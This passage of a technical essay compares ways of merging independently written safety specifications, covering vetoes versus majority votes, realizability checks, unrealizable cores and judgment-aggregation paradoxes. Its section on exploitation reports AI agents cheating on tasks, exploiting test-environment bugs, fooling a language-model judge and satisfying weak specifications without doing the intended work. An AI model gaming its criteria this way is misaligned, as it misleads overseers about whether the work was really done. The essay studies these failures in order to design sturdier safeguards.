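| No further training | 14.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness alone | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Average | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Both required | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Gate | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

Averaging the two criteria rewarded the models for meeting the easier one. When one criterion was brevity, the models learned to guess in about nine tokens instead of working through the problem. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of the training, that this happens under any rule that treats the two criteria alike and gives credit for meeting just one.

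That theorem does not cover requiring both criteria, but doing so worked much better than the average in only one of the four settings and about as badly in the other three. With brevity, the problem was probably that most worked solutions were too long to earn any reward, while a guess was occasionally right. The requirement itself was not at fault, because a wrong guess does not satisfy it. Better behaviour was possible, since 33% of the larger model's answers were both short and correct under the gate, compared with 21% when training required both. A planner that compares finished plans would not have this problem, but one that learns by trial and error might.

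The flawed check works like a specification that forbids 95% of the acceptable behaviours, so it shows how much damage a mistaken veto can do. When both criteria were required, the smaller model lost a fifth of the success it had with correctness alone. The larger model lost almost all of its success and gave negative answers 76% of the time. The gate avoids this, but somebody has to know which criterion should take priority. Li and colleagues train briefly on each criterion alone and prioritize the one that changes the model least. Two criteria are too few to distinguish conjunction from majority rule, as were the pairs in the clinical-trial experiment.

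*Gaia2* (2026) reports that an additional check did close a gap. During training, an agent learned to write output that led a language-model judge to approve wrong results. The developers saw no further exploitation after they added a check on style. This favours the veto, but they wrote the check after seeing the exploit, whereas independent specification authors have to foresee the danger.

### Optimizing against a formal specification

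A few experiments optimize against formal specifications, but none of them merges specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes rewarding a model for writing programs that a verifier could prove correct. The model found programs that met a weak specification without carrying out the intended task. The verifier made no mistake in these cases, but errors in the specifications made them too permissive.

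When the model also writes the specification, it can succeed by writing one that rules out almost nothing. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore gives no reward for a trivial specification, or for one that comes with changes to the program it describes. *TLA-Prover* (2026) plants faults in a design and checks that the specification detects them. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) freezes the specification before training and lets a separate audit overrule the verifier. All three methods reject a result that fails any one of several checks. However, those checks were designed to complement one another, unlike five specifications written independently from the same brief.

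### Exploitation by current systems

A merging rule needs to withstand strong optimization because current AI systems exploit gaps in their criteria. The clearest recent example is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model tested in June by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate depends on how one treats cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

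| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The first row requires a model to reach the result by permitted means, while the last row requires only the result. The added requirement shortens the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR considers none of the figures robust. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate of cheating. OpenAI had to approve the report, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

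Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents tasks that were easy to cheat on and observed explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on an open-weight model, describes agents that passed tests by obtaining existing bug fixes instead of repairing the bugs themselves. The developers responded partly by removing files that could reveal the solution.

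In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length. Some of those failures may be ordinary mistakes rather than cheating. Hidden tests have to differ enough from the visible ones to be useful. In *EvilGenie*, hidden tests detected little cheating that a language-model judge had not already found.

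In each of these cases, the agents exploited a single set of criteria. These cases give reason to expect that agents would search for gaps in a merged specification, but cannot show which merging rule would leave fewer gaps.

### The missing experiment

A simulated chemistry laboratory would suit a direct test. Before anyone writes a specification, the organisers would list several hundred hazards in the simulator and a similar number of safe acts that look dangerous, and keep both lists secret. The simulator's variables would have to cover every hazard, because authors could not forbid one that the variables left out. Some hazards should save time and others should waste it, because a planner has no reason to seek out those that waste time.

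At least 21 authors would then write specifications from the same brief without contact. To use these specifications efficiently, the organisers could test every possible panel of five authors, much as Afrin and Shihab's experiment tested every possible panel of its five judges. With 21 authors, there would be 20,349 such panels, and each could be tested at every threshold from one of five to five of five. The organisers could then compare both rules on the same authors, tasks and candidate plans. Because the panels overlap, they would have to base their margins of error on the number of authors and tasks.

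The experiment must also vary the search effort. The next table shows how often a planner would choose a harmful plan if it draws permitted plans at random and keeps the highest-scoring one. The table uses the earlier examples of equal and mixed difficulty. It assumes that one plan in a hundred is hazardous, that there are very many different hazards, and that every hazardous plan outscores every safe one.

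| Permitted plans compared | Majority, equal difficulty | Conjunction, equal difficulty | Majority, mixed difficulty | Conjunction, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.0005% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 0.05% | 19% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 0.5% | 88% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 5.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An experiment should test numbers of plans between one and a million, because both rules would look safe with a single plan and useless with a million. Where the rules differ within that range depends on how much the authors' errors overlap. A second group of runs should use an AI that reads the formulas and looks for omissions instead of drawing plans at random. A third should train a planner by reinforcement learning, in case it gets stuck as the models in Li and colleagues' brevity experiment did.

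The organisers would count harmful plans using their secret list. Another panel of judges would be a poor substitute. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counted a grader's approval as wrong only when every member of a reference panel rejected it, and describes the result as a lower bound on exploitation. The organisers would also record the best score each rule allows and the tasks for which it allows no plan.

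Conjunction will almost certainly allow fewer harmful plans than majority vote, because it allows fewer plans overall. To test whether single authors' vetoes pick out harmful plans better than chance, the organisers could take the majority-vote specification and forbid further plans at random until it allows as few as conjunction does. If conjunction were no safer than this control, these vetoes would not be useful evidence of harm.

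Language models could write the specifications for a first version of the test, since the coding-agent and clinical-trial studies show that they can produce many versions of the same task cheaply. A smaller group of engineers could then work from the same brief. If the engineers and the models overlook the same hazards at similar rates, the model results would be a reasonable guide to specifications written by people.

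## When does requiring every specification leave nothing useful to do?

Requiring every specification makes a system safer by removing behaviours, but it can remove so many that the system has no useful work left, even if each specification is reasonable. *Combining Partial Specifications using Alternating Interface Automata* (Janssen, 2020) describes a vending machine with several independent specifications. After a customer presses one of its buttons, one specification allows tea or tea with milk, and another allows coffee with milk or tea with milk, so requiring both leaves only tea with milk. Suppose a third specification allowed only plain tea or coffee with milk. Any two specifications would still have a drink in common, but no drink would satisfy all three, so the machine would have nothing to serve. A majority vote would allow each of the three drinks.

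### Impossible, out of reach or idle

A specification is *satisfiable* if at least one behaviour meets it. Suppose one author requires the fume hood's fan to run at every step, and another requires it to stop at some point so that staff can change the filter. No behaviour meets both requirements, so their conjunction is unsatisfiable.

A satisfiable specification can still be useless, because the system does not control everything that happens. A specification is *realizable* if the system has a strategy that meets it whatever the environment does. The rules in the next table, each written by a different author, show the difference between satisfiable and realizable. The robot arm controls "pouring" and "stop" (the arm halts at some point during the step), and the environment controls when the alarm sounds.

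| Name | Formula | Meaning | A strategy that meets it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm rule | G (alarm → X stop) | After an alarm, the arm halts at the next step | Halt at every step |
| Spill rule | G (pouring → X ¬stop) | After pouring, the arm does not halt at the next step, because a tilted flask would spill | Never halt |
| Work rule | GF pouring | However long the system has run, the arm will pour again | Pour at every step |

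Any two of these rules are realizable together. An arm that pours and then halts within every step meets the alarm rule and the work rule. One that pours at every step and never halts meets the spill rule and the work rule. The alarm rule and the spill rule conflict if the alarm sounds during a pour, because the alarm rule requires a halt at the next step and the spill rule forbids it. If an arm has to decide whether to pour before it knows whether the alarm will sound, it can be sure of meeting both rules only by never pouring.

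Adding the work rule therefore makes the set unrealizable. The set is still satisfiable, because the arm can keep pouring and meet all three rules if the alarm never sounds. A satisfiability check would pass, and the problem would appear only when the alarm first sounded during a pour.

The order of events within a step matters. *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011) distinguishes *Mealy-type* systems, which see the current input before choosing an output, from *Moore-type* systems, which have to choose first. A Mealy-type arm could meet the alarm rule and the spill rule by pouring only in steps without an alarm, but it could not guarantee all three rules, because an alarm that never stopped would keep it from ever pouring. If a pour takes several steps, seeing the alarm first doesn't help, because the alarm can start halfway through. An organiser has to check which order a tool assumes.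 In the game that *SemML 2.0* (2026) solves, the environment typically chooses first, which would suit a Mealy-type arm but be too optimistic for a Moore-type one.

If the specifications contain only prohibitions, their conjunction may be realizable just because the robot can satisfy them all by staying idle. A verifier is correct to certify an idle robot in this case, so the problem can't be detected from the certificate. The organisers can detect it by adding the task itself as a requirement, as the work rule does, and checking whether the enlarged set is still realizable.

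*Timed I/O Automata* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) shows step by step how a merge can produce idleness. When they conjoin two specifications, the result may contain new error states, in which no system can continue as the specifications require. They then compute a strategy that avoids those states in every environment and remove everything outside it. In the laboratory, an alarm during a pour leads to an error state. The arm cannot silence the alarm, so avoiding the error means removing the pour.

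A majority vote would get this laboratory working again, but dangerously. An arm that pours at every step and never halts satisfies two of the three rules while ignoring every alarm. A majority vote can also rule out every behaviour. If five authors each require waste collection at a different hour and at no other time, no behaviour satisfies more than one of the five requirements.

### Finding the clash

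Tools can detect these failures even when no one knows which author is right. *Consistency Checking of Functional Requirements* (2018) turns the question of whether a set of requirements is consistent into a satisfiability check in linear temporal logic (LTL). That problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory an algorithm needs grows polynomially with the length of the formula, but the time may grow exponentially.

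Realizability is harder because the tool has to find a winning strategy in a game against the environment. *Synthesis from LTL Specifications with Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) notes that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL, so the time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. For scale, 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, while 2 to the power of 2¹⁰ has 309 digits.

Restricting the specification language makes realizability easier to check. Arteche and Hermo (2021), in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments*, proved that the problem is only EXP-complete for a fragment that covers prohibitions such as the alarm rule and the spill rule, but not the work rule. Researchers had conjectured the doubly exponential bound for this fragment. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) points out that realizability is undecidable in general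 when quantities such as temperature can take infinitely many values, though its approximate method solved most of the test models.

Once a tool has found a clash, people need to locate it. An *unsatisfiable core* is a part of the specification that is unsatisfiable by itself. *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012) argues that automated help in finding one is crucial because real specifications can run to hundreds of pages. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, study the counterpart for realizability, a set of requirements that is unrealizable together but becomes realizable if any one is removed. The alarm rule, the spill rule and the work rule form such a core, which checking the authors' specifications in pairs would have missed.

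Maoz and Shalom give the example of a specification for a lift that serves three floors. The lift must start on the first floor, move at most one floor at a time, never go up unless somebody has pressed a button, eventually answer every request, and keep visiting every floor. If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can never leave the first floor, so it can't keep visiting every floor. Their algorithm finds six cores in this specification. Only the rule against going up without a request is in all six, so it is the only rule whose removal or weakening could repair the specification by itself.

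They also examined 227 specifications for Lego robots, written by third-year computer science students, and found 40 unrealizable. Of those, 28 had more than one core and four had at least a hundred. The cores were short, typically about a fifth of the requirements. The organisers of a merged specification could therefore use a core to narrow the problem to a few clauses and their authors, but repairing one core would often leave others.

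The student figures concern specifications that were unrealizable before anyone merged them. Adding requirements to an unrealizable specification never makes it realizable, so one such specification makes the whole conjunction unrealizable. If each of five authors had the students' 18% rate, at least one specification would be unrealizable 62% of the time. The organisers can avoid this with little effort by having each author test her own specification, together with the task, before submitting it. She doesn't need to see anyone else's work, so the test preserves the authors' independence.

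Similar tools exist for authors who don't write logic. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses rules of the form "when this happens, then do that, unless". Eight people, some without technical training, wrote 233 such rules for systems such as care robots and drones. The analysis found 62 issues, including conflicts and rules that prevent a system from doing its job. The total also counts redundant rules and gaps, so it overstates how often the rules blocked something. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) turns the proof of a problem into a readable diagnosis, and *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses language models to help people such as lawyers and ethicists understand and resolve problems.

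*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a patient-monitoring system with a conflict much like the alarm during a pour. One rule forbids tracking the patient's vital signs outdoors once the patient's new consent settings take effect. Another requires tracking to continue once it has begun. If the settings change during a walk, the controller gets stuck because it cannot obey both rules.

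### Defects in a benchmark of specifications

Careful review does not reliably remove such clashes. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 software projects, with 2,705 specifications, that tests whether AI agents can write code and prove it correct. An agent solves a project only if it proves every specification, so a single impossible one blocks the project. The benchmark therefore also accepts proofs that the supplied code violates a specification, that no code could meet it, or that several specifications can be met individually but not together.

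During development, this audit revealed 38 confirmed defects in nine projects, plus six groups of specifications that could not all be satisfied at once. Ye and colleagues judged every case by hand against the original software. For 34 of the 38 defects, the agent's own proof passed the machine check. The team reconstructed the proof for three more and reproduced a computation for the last. They repaired all the defects before the evaluation they report.

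Only one of the 38 defects was a direct conflict between specifications. Of the rest, mistranslated definitions caused 18, missing conditions 17, and a mismatch with the supplied code two. The conflict concerned a function that decodes Base64, a way of writing data as text. One specification required a special result for "=", which Base64 uses as padding. Another required the function to reject every character in certain ranges, one of which included "=". Reviewers had missed the contradiction, but an agent proved it in one line.

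The defects were also heavily clustered, with 16 of the 38 in a single project. If they had been scattered at random among the specifications, they would have affected about 23 projects instead of nine. Clustering makes conjunction less likely to fail in any given project, as it did with the restrictive errors discussed earlier.

Ye and colleagues ran the audit with two agents. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the defects and Codex found 30. They had 25 in common, so together they found 38. If the agents' misses were independent, the total would be about 33 × 30 / 25, or 40, which would leave two undiscovered. But defects that are hard for one agent to find may also be hard for the other, so more could remain. The audit also doesn't measure how often independent authors contradict one another, because a single team curated these specifications. The clinical-trial experiment described earlier comes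 closer to measuring that.

### More authors, more blocked tasks

Some clauses rule out the whole task, such as a ban on open flasks in a laboratory that can't work without them. Suppose each author has a 5% chance of writing such a clause, independently of the others. Requiring every specification rules out the task if even one author writes one, while a majority vote rules it out only if more than half do.

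| Authors | Conjunction loses the task | Majority rule loses the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 43% | 0.0006% |
| 21 | 66% | under 0.0001% |

With 14 or more authors, requiring every specification is more likely to rule out the task than to allow it. This is a serious objection to the earlier idea of adding dozens of authors with vetoes to make up for shared omissions.

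Clashes between authors add to the risk. Five authors form ten pairs, and if each pair has a 1% chance of writing clauses that block the task only in combination, requiring all five specifications blocks the task 30% of the time instead of 23%. With 21 authors there are 210 pairs, and these clashes alone would block the task 88% of the time. One clashing pair does not block the task under a majority vote of five if the other three authors' specifications are compatible.

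Shared errors narrow the gap between the two rules. Suppose one brief in ten is worded so that half of all authors write a task-blocking clause, and the other briefs never lead to one. The average rate is still 5%, but with five authors, requiring all five specifications now blocks the task 9.7% of the time, and a majority vote blocks it 5% of the time.

### Who gives way

Maoz and Shalom note that repairing an unrealizable conjunction by weakening requirements means weakening at least one requirement in every core. The logic doesn't determine which one. A policy of changing as little as possible can be dangerous for safety specifications. If four writers' specifications work together and the fifth blocks the task, the smallest change is to drop the fifth. The organisers would then have overruled a lone objector, as a vote would have done, even though they chose conjunction to protect such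 objectors.

A clause that blocks all useful work may be too strict and still be the only one that guards against a real danger. Suppose only one author remembers that it is dangerous to store nitric acid beside acetone, and she forbids having both in the same room. The laboratory has one room and needs both chemicals, so her clause stops all the work. If the organisers delete it, nothing in the merged specification keeps the bottles apart. A better repair would forbid putting them on the same shelf. Somebody has to ask her what she was worried about to find that repair, because her clause doesn't include the reason.

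Adding an exception to a rule can open a new gap. Changing the alarm rule so that it applies only when the arm isn't pouring would resolve the clash in the pouring example. All three rules would then be realizable together, but an arm that poured at every step would never have to respond to an alarm. A planner that gains from pouring would have an incentive to find this strategy. Changing the spill rule instead, so that the arm may halt after an alarm even if it was pouring, would allow an occasional spill but leave the alarm rule intact.

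Another option is to keep the rules and add an assumption about the environment. If we assume that alarms never last forever, a Mealy-type arm with one-step pours can satisfy all three rules. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, and if an alarm did last forever, the arm would no longer have to follow the work rule. Ye and colleagues made this kind of repair to three specifications that had to hold for every possible way of comparing two database keys. After an agent refuted them, in one case with a comparison that always gives the same answer, the team added the condition that comparisons follow basic laws.

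Repaired specifications also need checking. When Ye and colleagues corrected four specifications about counting bits, their first draft was unsound, and the second auditor rejected it. For these four and three related specifications, they then proved that the supplied code satisfied the repaired versions, instead of only confirming that the old counterexample no longer worked. They could do this because they had working code and the original software to compare against, which authors specifying a new laboratory do not have.

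Another option is to rank the rules. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that an autonomous vehicle sometimes cannot meet all its safety requirements at once, and it criticises approaches that combine them in one formula for ignoring that some matter more than others. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) mentions a system that must both keep records for auditors and minimise the data it holds. The paper recommends marking which constraints are mandatory, which can give way and which need a human decision. Such rankings lead towards ways of merging specifications that don't give every one a veto.

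In practice, authors are likely to settle most clashes by talking. Unlike a vote, discussion can reveal whether four authors considered a danger and dismissed it or never thought of it. Four people who forgot about storage may agree with the fifth once she explains the danger. But an author who hears four colleagues call her clause excessive may withdraw a correct warning. If discussion always ended in the majority's view, requiring every specification would give the same result as a majority vote on every clause discussed.

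The five approvals are no longer independent after the discussion, because everyone has heard the same arguments. The organisers can limit this loss by keeping the original specifications, showing the specifications' authors only the clauses in a core, and asking someone who took no part to check the repair. They should also record the reasons for the repair. *ArgRE* (2026) records such reasons for software agents that negotiate requirements. In its example of a self-driving car, a safety agent requires 500 milliseconds to verify the sensor data, while an efficiency agent requires the check to fit the planning cycle's limit of 30 milliseconds. The system keeps a graph that shows the arguments, which ones attack which, and which ones it accepted. If the car later misreads its sensors, engineers can look up why the system rejected the longer check.

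### A visible deadlock or a silent gap

A defender of conjunction can reply that a deadlock is a better failure than a gap in the specification. If the merged specification allows no useful plan, the staff notice on the first morning, before anyone has been hurt, whereas a gap may stay hidden until it causes an accident. The tools described above can also prove that a deadlock exists, but no consistency check can find a danger that every author left out.

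This reply is strong when a realizability check finds the deadlock before the system starts, but weaker when a clash appears during operation, because the system may then be unable to stop safely. It also assumes that the failure is total. A conjunction that cuts the laboratory's output by two thirds may look like ordinary slowness, and people may tolerate it for months without asking whether the restrictions are justified.

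The main limit of this reply is that people may respond to a deadlock by removing the safeguard. A laboratory that cannot work still has customers waiting and staff to pay, so its managers have a strong incentive to weaken the specification or switch it off, just as factory workers sometimes disable an interlock that stops their machine too often. The benefit of requiring every specification therefore depends on how the organisers respond to a deadlock. The next table is based on five authors who each miss 20% of hazards and have a 5% chance of writing a task-blocking clause, with all errors independent. For comparison, a majority vote from the start lets through 5.8% of hazards.

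| Response when conjunction blocks the task | Hazards let through, averaged over all projects |
|---|---|
| Narrow the blocking clauses and change nothing else | 0.03% |
| Drop every specification that has a blocking clause | 0.08% |
| Switch to a majority vote | 1.3% |
| Run the system with no specification | 23% |

Conjunction remains much safer than a majority vote under every response to deadlock except switching the specification off. If managers switch it off in more than about 26% of deadlocks and leave the laboratory idle in the rest, conjunction lets through more hazards than a majority vote. That threshold rises to about 61% in the earlier example where some hazards are much harder to spot than others, because a majority vote already misses so many hazards there.

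## Should the vote be on whole behaviours, clauses or single steps?

A majority vote on the specifications can be taken in at least three ways. So far, the vote has been on a whole behaviour, such as the laboratory's full day, which is allowed if more than half of the specifications allow it. An engineer could instead take a vote at every step of the day, or keep only the clauses that most authors wrote. These methods can give different results for the same plan, and the last two can allow a plan that every author forbids.

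### Counting whole behaviours

If φᵢ is the formula that author i wrote, the rule that at least k of n specifications must allow a behaviour is

⋁ ( ⋀ φᵢ over the authors i in S ), over all groups S of k authors

A planner satisfies this formula by finding one group of k authors whose specifications it meets in full. There are ten possible groups for three of five authors, 126 for five of nine, and 352,716 for eleven of 21. If each specification is ten pages long, the written-out formula takes 300 pages for three of five and 6,300 for five of nine.

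A tool can count votes instead of writing out the combined specification. It turns each specification into an automaton, a small machine that reads the day one step at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. It then runs the automata side by side, with the combined state being the list of their separate states, and allows the day if at least k automata end in an accepting state. *Complexity of Prefix-Convex Regular Languages* (2016) uses the same combined machine for every Boolean combination of two automata, such as "and" or "or", and changes only which combined states accept. According to *A Survey on Operational State Complexity* (2015), the worst case for any Boolean combination is the product of the automata's sizes, the same as for requiring all of them. Five automata with ten states each therefore need at most 100,000 states under either rule. Nine would need up to a billion,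 so adding authors can greatly increase the number of states, while switching from conjunction to a majority vote does not raise the maximum.

Solvers that work with yes-or-no variables can count too. "At least five of nine allow it" means that at most four forbid it. Writing that out takes 126 conditions, one for each group of five. Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, cite an encoding by Sinz that would need 48. For a majority of 21, it would need 129 instead of 352,716. Such encodings add extra variables. In another of Sinz's encodings, which *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdos Discrepancy Properties* (2014) describes, these variables store running totals, such as whether at least two of the first four values are true.

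### Voting at every step

Suppose three authors have written specifications for the laboratory, and the planner proposes a day with three shortcuts.

| | Switch off the fume hood | Carry acid in an open beaker | Leave the hotplate on overnight | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | forbids | allows | allows | forbids |
| Author 2 | allows | forbids | allows | forbids |
| Author 3 | allows | allows | forbids | forbids |
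| Majority | allows | allows | allows | forbids |

Every step passes by two votes to one, yet all three authors reject the plan. Voting on each step is therefore laxer here than voting on whole behaviours, even if a behaviour needs only one approval to pass. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe the same pattern among three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Two of them agree that the danger is serious, two that the device would work, and two that they can bear the loss, but each employee doubts a different claim, so all three vote against.

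In temporal logic, the difference is whether "always" comes inside or outside the vote. Let aᵢ mean that author i allows the current step. The two versions are

whole behaviour: (G a₁ ∧ G a₂) ∨ (G a₁ ∧ G a₃) ∨ (G a₂ ∧ G a₃)

single steps: G ((a₁ ∧ a₂) ∨ (a₁ ∧ a₃) ∨ (a₂ ∧ a₃))

The first formula requires the same two authors to approve of the whole day, while the second lets the approving pair change from one step to the next. Any behaviour that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, so for specifications of this kind a vote at every step never forbids more than a vote on the whole. The second formula is also shorter to write in some notations. *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (2026) uses the expression [p, m], which is true when at least m agents satisfy p at the same moment. An engineer who used this notation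 for authors and wrote "always [approves, 2]" would get the second formula, perhaps without noticing the difference.

When the vote is on single steps, an optimizer can exploit the fact that a different majority can approve each step. With an odd number of authors, each step may break the rules of just under half of them, so three steps are enough to break every author's rules, whether there are three authors or 21. If each of these steps saves time, a search for the fastest permitted day will combine them.

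A vote on whole behaviours blocks this plan, but it would allow a day with only one of the shortcuts. If each day counts as a separate behaviour, the planner can switch off the hood on Monday, carry the open beaker on Tuesday and leave the hotplate on overnight on Wednesday. Voting by day then amounts to voting on longer steps. To prevent this, the organisers would have to treat the whole week as one behaviour or carry objections over from day to day.

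Voting at every step is better at overruling mistaken objections. Suppose each of five authors wrongly forbids 1% of safe steps, errors are independent across authors and steps, and a safe day has 100 steps. A majority vote at every step blocks the day 0.1% of the time, while a majority vote on the whole day blocks it 74% of the time, because most authors object to something. Conjunction blocks it 99% of the time. These figures exaggerate the difference, since a mistaken clause usually forbids the same kind of step repeatedly, and a planner can often find another route. Still, an organiser who votes on whole days needs authors who rarely forbid safe steps.

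When the specifications only forbid individual steps, conjunction gives the same result whether it is applied to each step or to the whole plan. Every author accepts the whole plan exactly when no author forbids any of its steps, so G a₁ ∧ G a₂ ∧ G a₃ is equivalent to G (a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ a₃). An engineer can therefore check each step against every specification without weakening the rule.

Many clauses relate one step to another, though. The leak formula from the beginning forbids a leak at step 40 followed by a silent alarm at step 41, but allows either alone, so a check has to take earlier steps into account. Doing so also fixes the majority rule for prohibitions, because once the planner breaks an author's rule, her objection stands for the rest of the behaviour. In the example, switching off the hood produces one objection and carrying the open beaker produces a second, so the plan loses its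 majority. "Eventually" needs a further check at the end of the day, because a vessel that is still open might be sealed before then.

### Voting on clauses

Organisers may prefer to vote on clauses because people can read and discuss them one at a time. Voting on clauses can also remove an author's mistaken ban on open flasks while keeping the rest of her specification. But it has the same weakness as voting at every step. In the example above, each of the three prohibitions has only one supporter, so the vote drops all three and the merged specification allows everything.

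Authors can also guard against the same danger in different ways. Suppose Author 1 bans acid from the lower shelf, Author 2 bans acetone from it, and Author 3 forgets about storage. Two of the three specifications forbid keeping acid beside acetone on that shelf, so a majority vote on whole behaviours forbids it. A vote on clauses allows it, because each ban appears in only one specification.

If each specification requires all its clauses, clause voting is never stricter than a majority vote on whole behaviours. Any majority whose specifications allow a behaviour includes at least one author from the majority that wrote a given clause, so the behaviour must satisfy that clause. Raising the threshold makes a vote on whole behaviours stricter but makes clause voting more permissive. Keeping a clause if even one author wrote it gives the conjunction of the specifications. Keeping it only if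 every author wrote it gives the weakest result, because a prohibition is lost if one author forgets to include it. An instruction to "require unanimity" could therefore give every author a veto over behaviours or leave almost no protection.

A clause vote can also produce a set of rules that no author wrote. The previous section's robot arm can guarantee any two of the alarm rule, the spill rule and the work rule, but not all three. Suppose three authors each write a different pair. Each specification is realizable, but each rule has two supporters, so the vote adopts all three, which the arm cannot guarantee together. Voting on whole behaviours would not help here, because any two of the specifications together contain all three rules.

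*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) shows that when an odd number of voters answer separate questions and all respect some constraint, the majority's answers are certain to respect it only if the constraint can be broken down into conditions that each involve at most two of the questions. Two clauses that contradict each other can't both win a majority if every author is consistent, because at least one author would have to accept both. But three clauses that conflict only when combined can all win, since each of three authors can accept a different pair.

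The authors may not like the result either. Suppose three authors each write a different one of three clauses, and two other authors write all three. Every clause passes by three votes to two, but three of the five authors agree more with a specification that has none of the clauses than with the adopted one. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) calls this outcome Anscombe's paradox. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports that it can't occur if the majorities average at least three quarters of the voters. When authors share an intent, the merged text may still be better than what the three authors wrote, since each of them may have forgotten two real dangers. But the organisers can't assume that the authors will endorse the merged specification because a majority voted for each clause.

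### The discursive dilemma

A vote can produce an outright contradiction when rejecting a statement means accepting its opposite, as it does when authors vote on the facts behind a rule. Let p be the statement that acetone vapour can build up under the hood, and q the statement that the hotplate can ignite it. All three authors agree that heating acetone there should be forbidden if and only if p and q are both true.

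| | p | q | p ∧ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each author is consistent, but majorities hold that the vapour can build up, that the hotplate can ignite it, and that these are not both true. Legal scholars first described this problem in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit call the general form the *discursive dilemma*. A group can vote on the premises p and q and deduce the conclusion, which here forbids the heating. If the group votes directly on the conclusion instead, the heating is allowed.

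Voting on the premises can catch more real hazards than voting on the conclusion. If p and q are both true and each author judges each of them correctly 80% of the time, independently, a majority of three gets both right 80% of the time. A single author gets both right only 64% of the time, so a majority vote on the conclusion catches the hazard in 70% of cases. Letting any one author forbid the heating would catch it in 95%. But the premises have to be put to a vote, which can't happen for a danger that nobody thought of.

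List and Pettit prove that the dilemma is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider two or more people who judge a set of statements that includes p, q, p ∧ q and its negation, and they place three conditions on the method for combining the judgments:

- *Universal domain*: the method accepts any combination of judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are rational.
- *Anonymity*: exchanging the judgments of two people doesn't change the result.
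- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The group's judgments should also be as rational as each person's. They should be complete (the group accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts anything on the list that follows from what it has accepted). No method can satisfy all of these demands.

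For three people, the proof needs only the table above. Exactly two people accept each of p, q and "not both". Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat the three statements alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept p ∧ q, which implies p, a statement it did not accept. The argument doesn't depend on a threshold, so changing the number of votes needed doesn't help.

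A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the demands. It can put one person in charge, vote only on independent premises and deduce the rest, or leave some statements undecided. List and Pettit warn that most groups would be unable to act if they left every disputed statement undecided. A safety specification carries the opposite risk, because an undecided prohibition forbids nothing and the planner can go ahead. List and Pettit also report that a vote on k statements stays consistent if acceptance requires more than (k − 1)/k of the voters, which is more than two thirds for three statements. If organisers apply this threshold to clauses, they keep the specification consistent by dropping prohibitions that fall short of it.

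Voting on whole behaviours avoids the contradiction because each behaviour gets a separate vote, and no result follows logically from any other. Any combination of results therefore gives a consistent set of allowed behaviours, though the set may be empty.

### Assumptions that cancel the guarantees

Specifications often promise something only under an assumption about the environment. Suppose Author 1 assumes that the mains power stays on all day (A₁) and requires the fume hood to run all day (G₁). Author 2 assumes that the power fails at some point (A₂) and requires every battery-powered heater to be off from then on (G₂). There are two tempting ways to combine their work:

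(A₁ → G₁) ∧ (A₂ → G₂)

(A₁ ∧ A₂) → (G₁ ∧ G₂)

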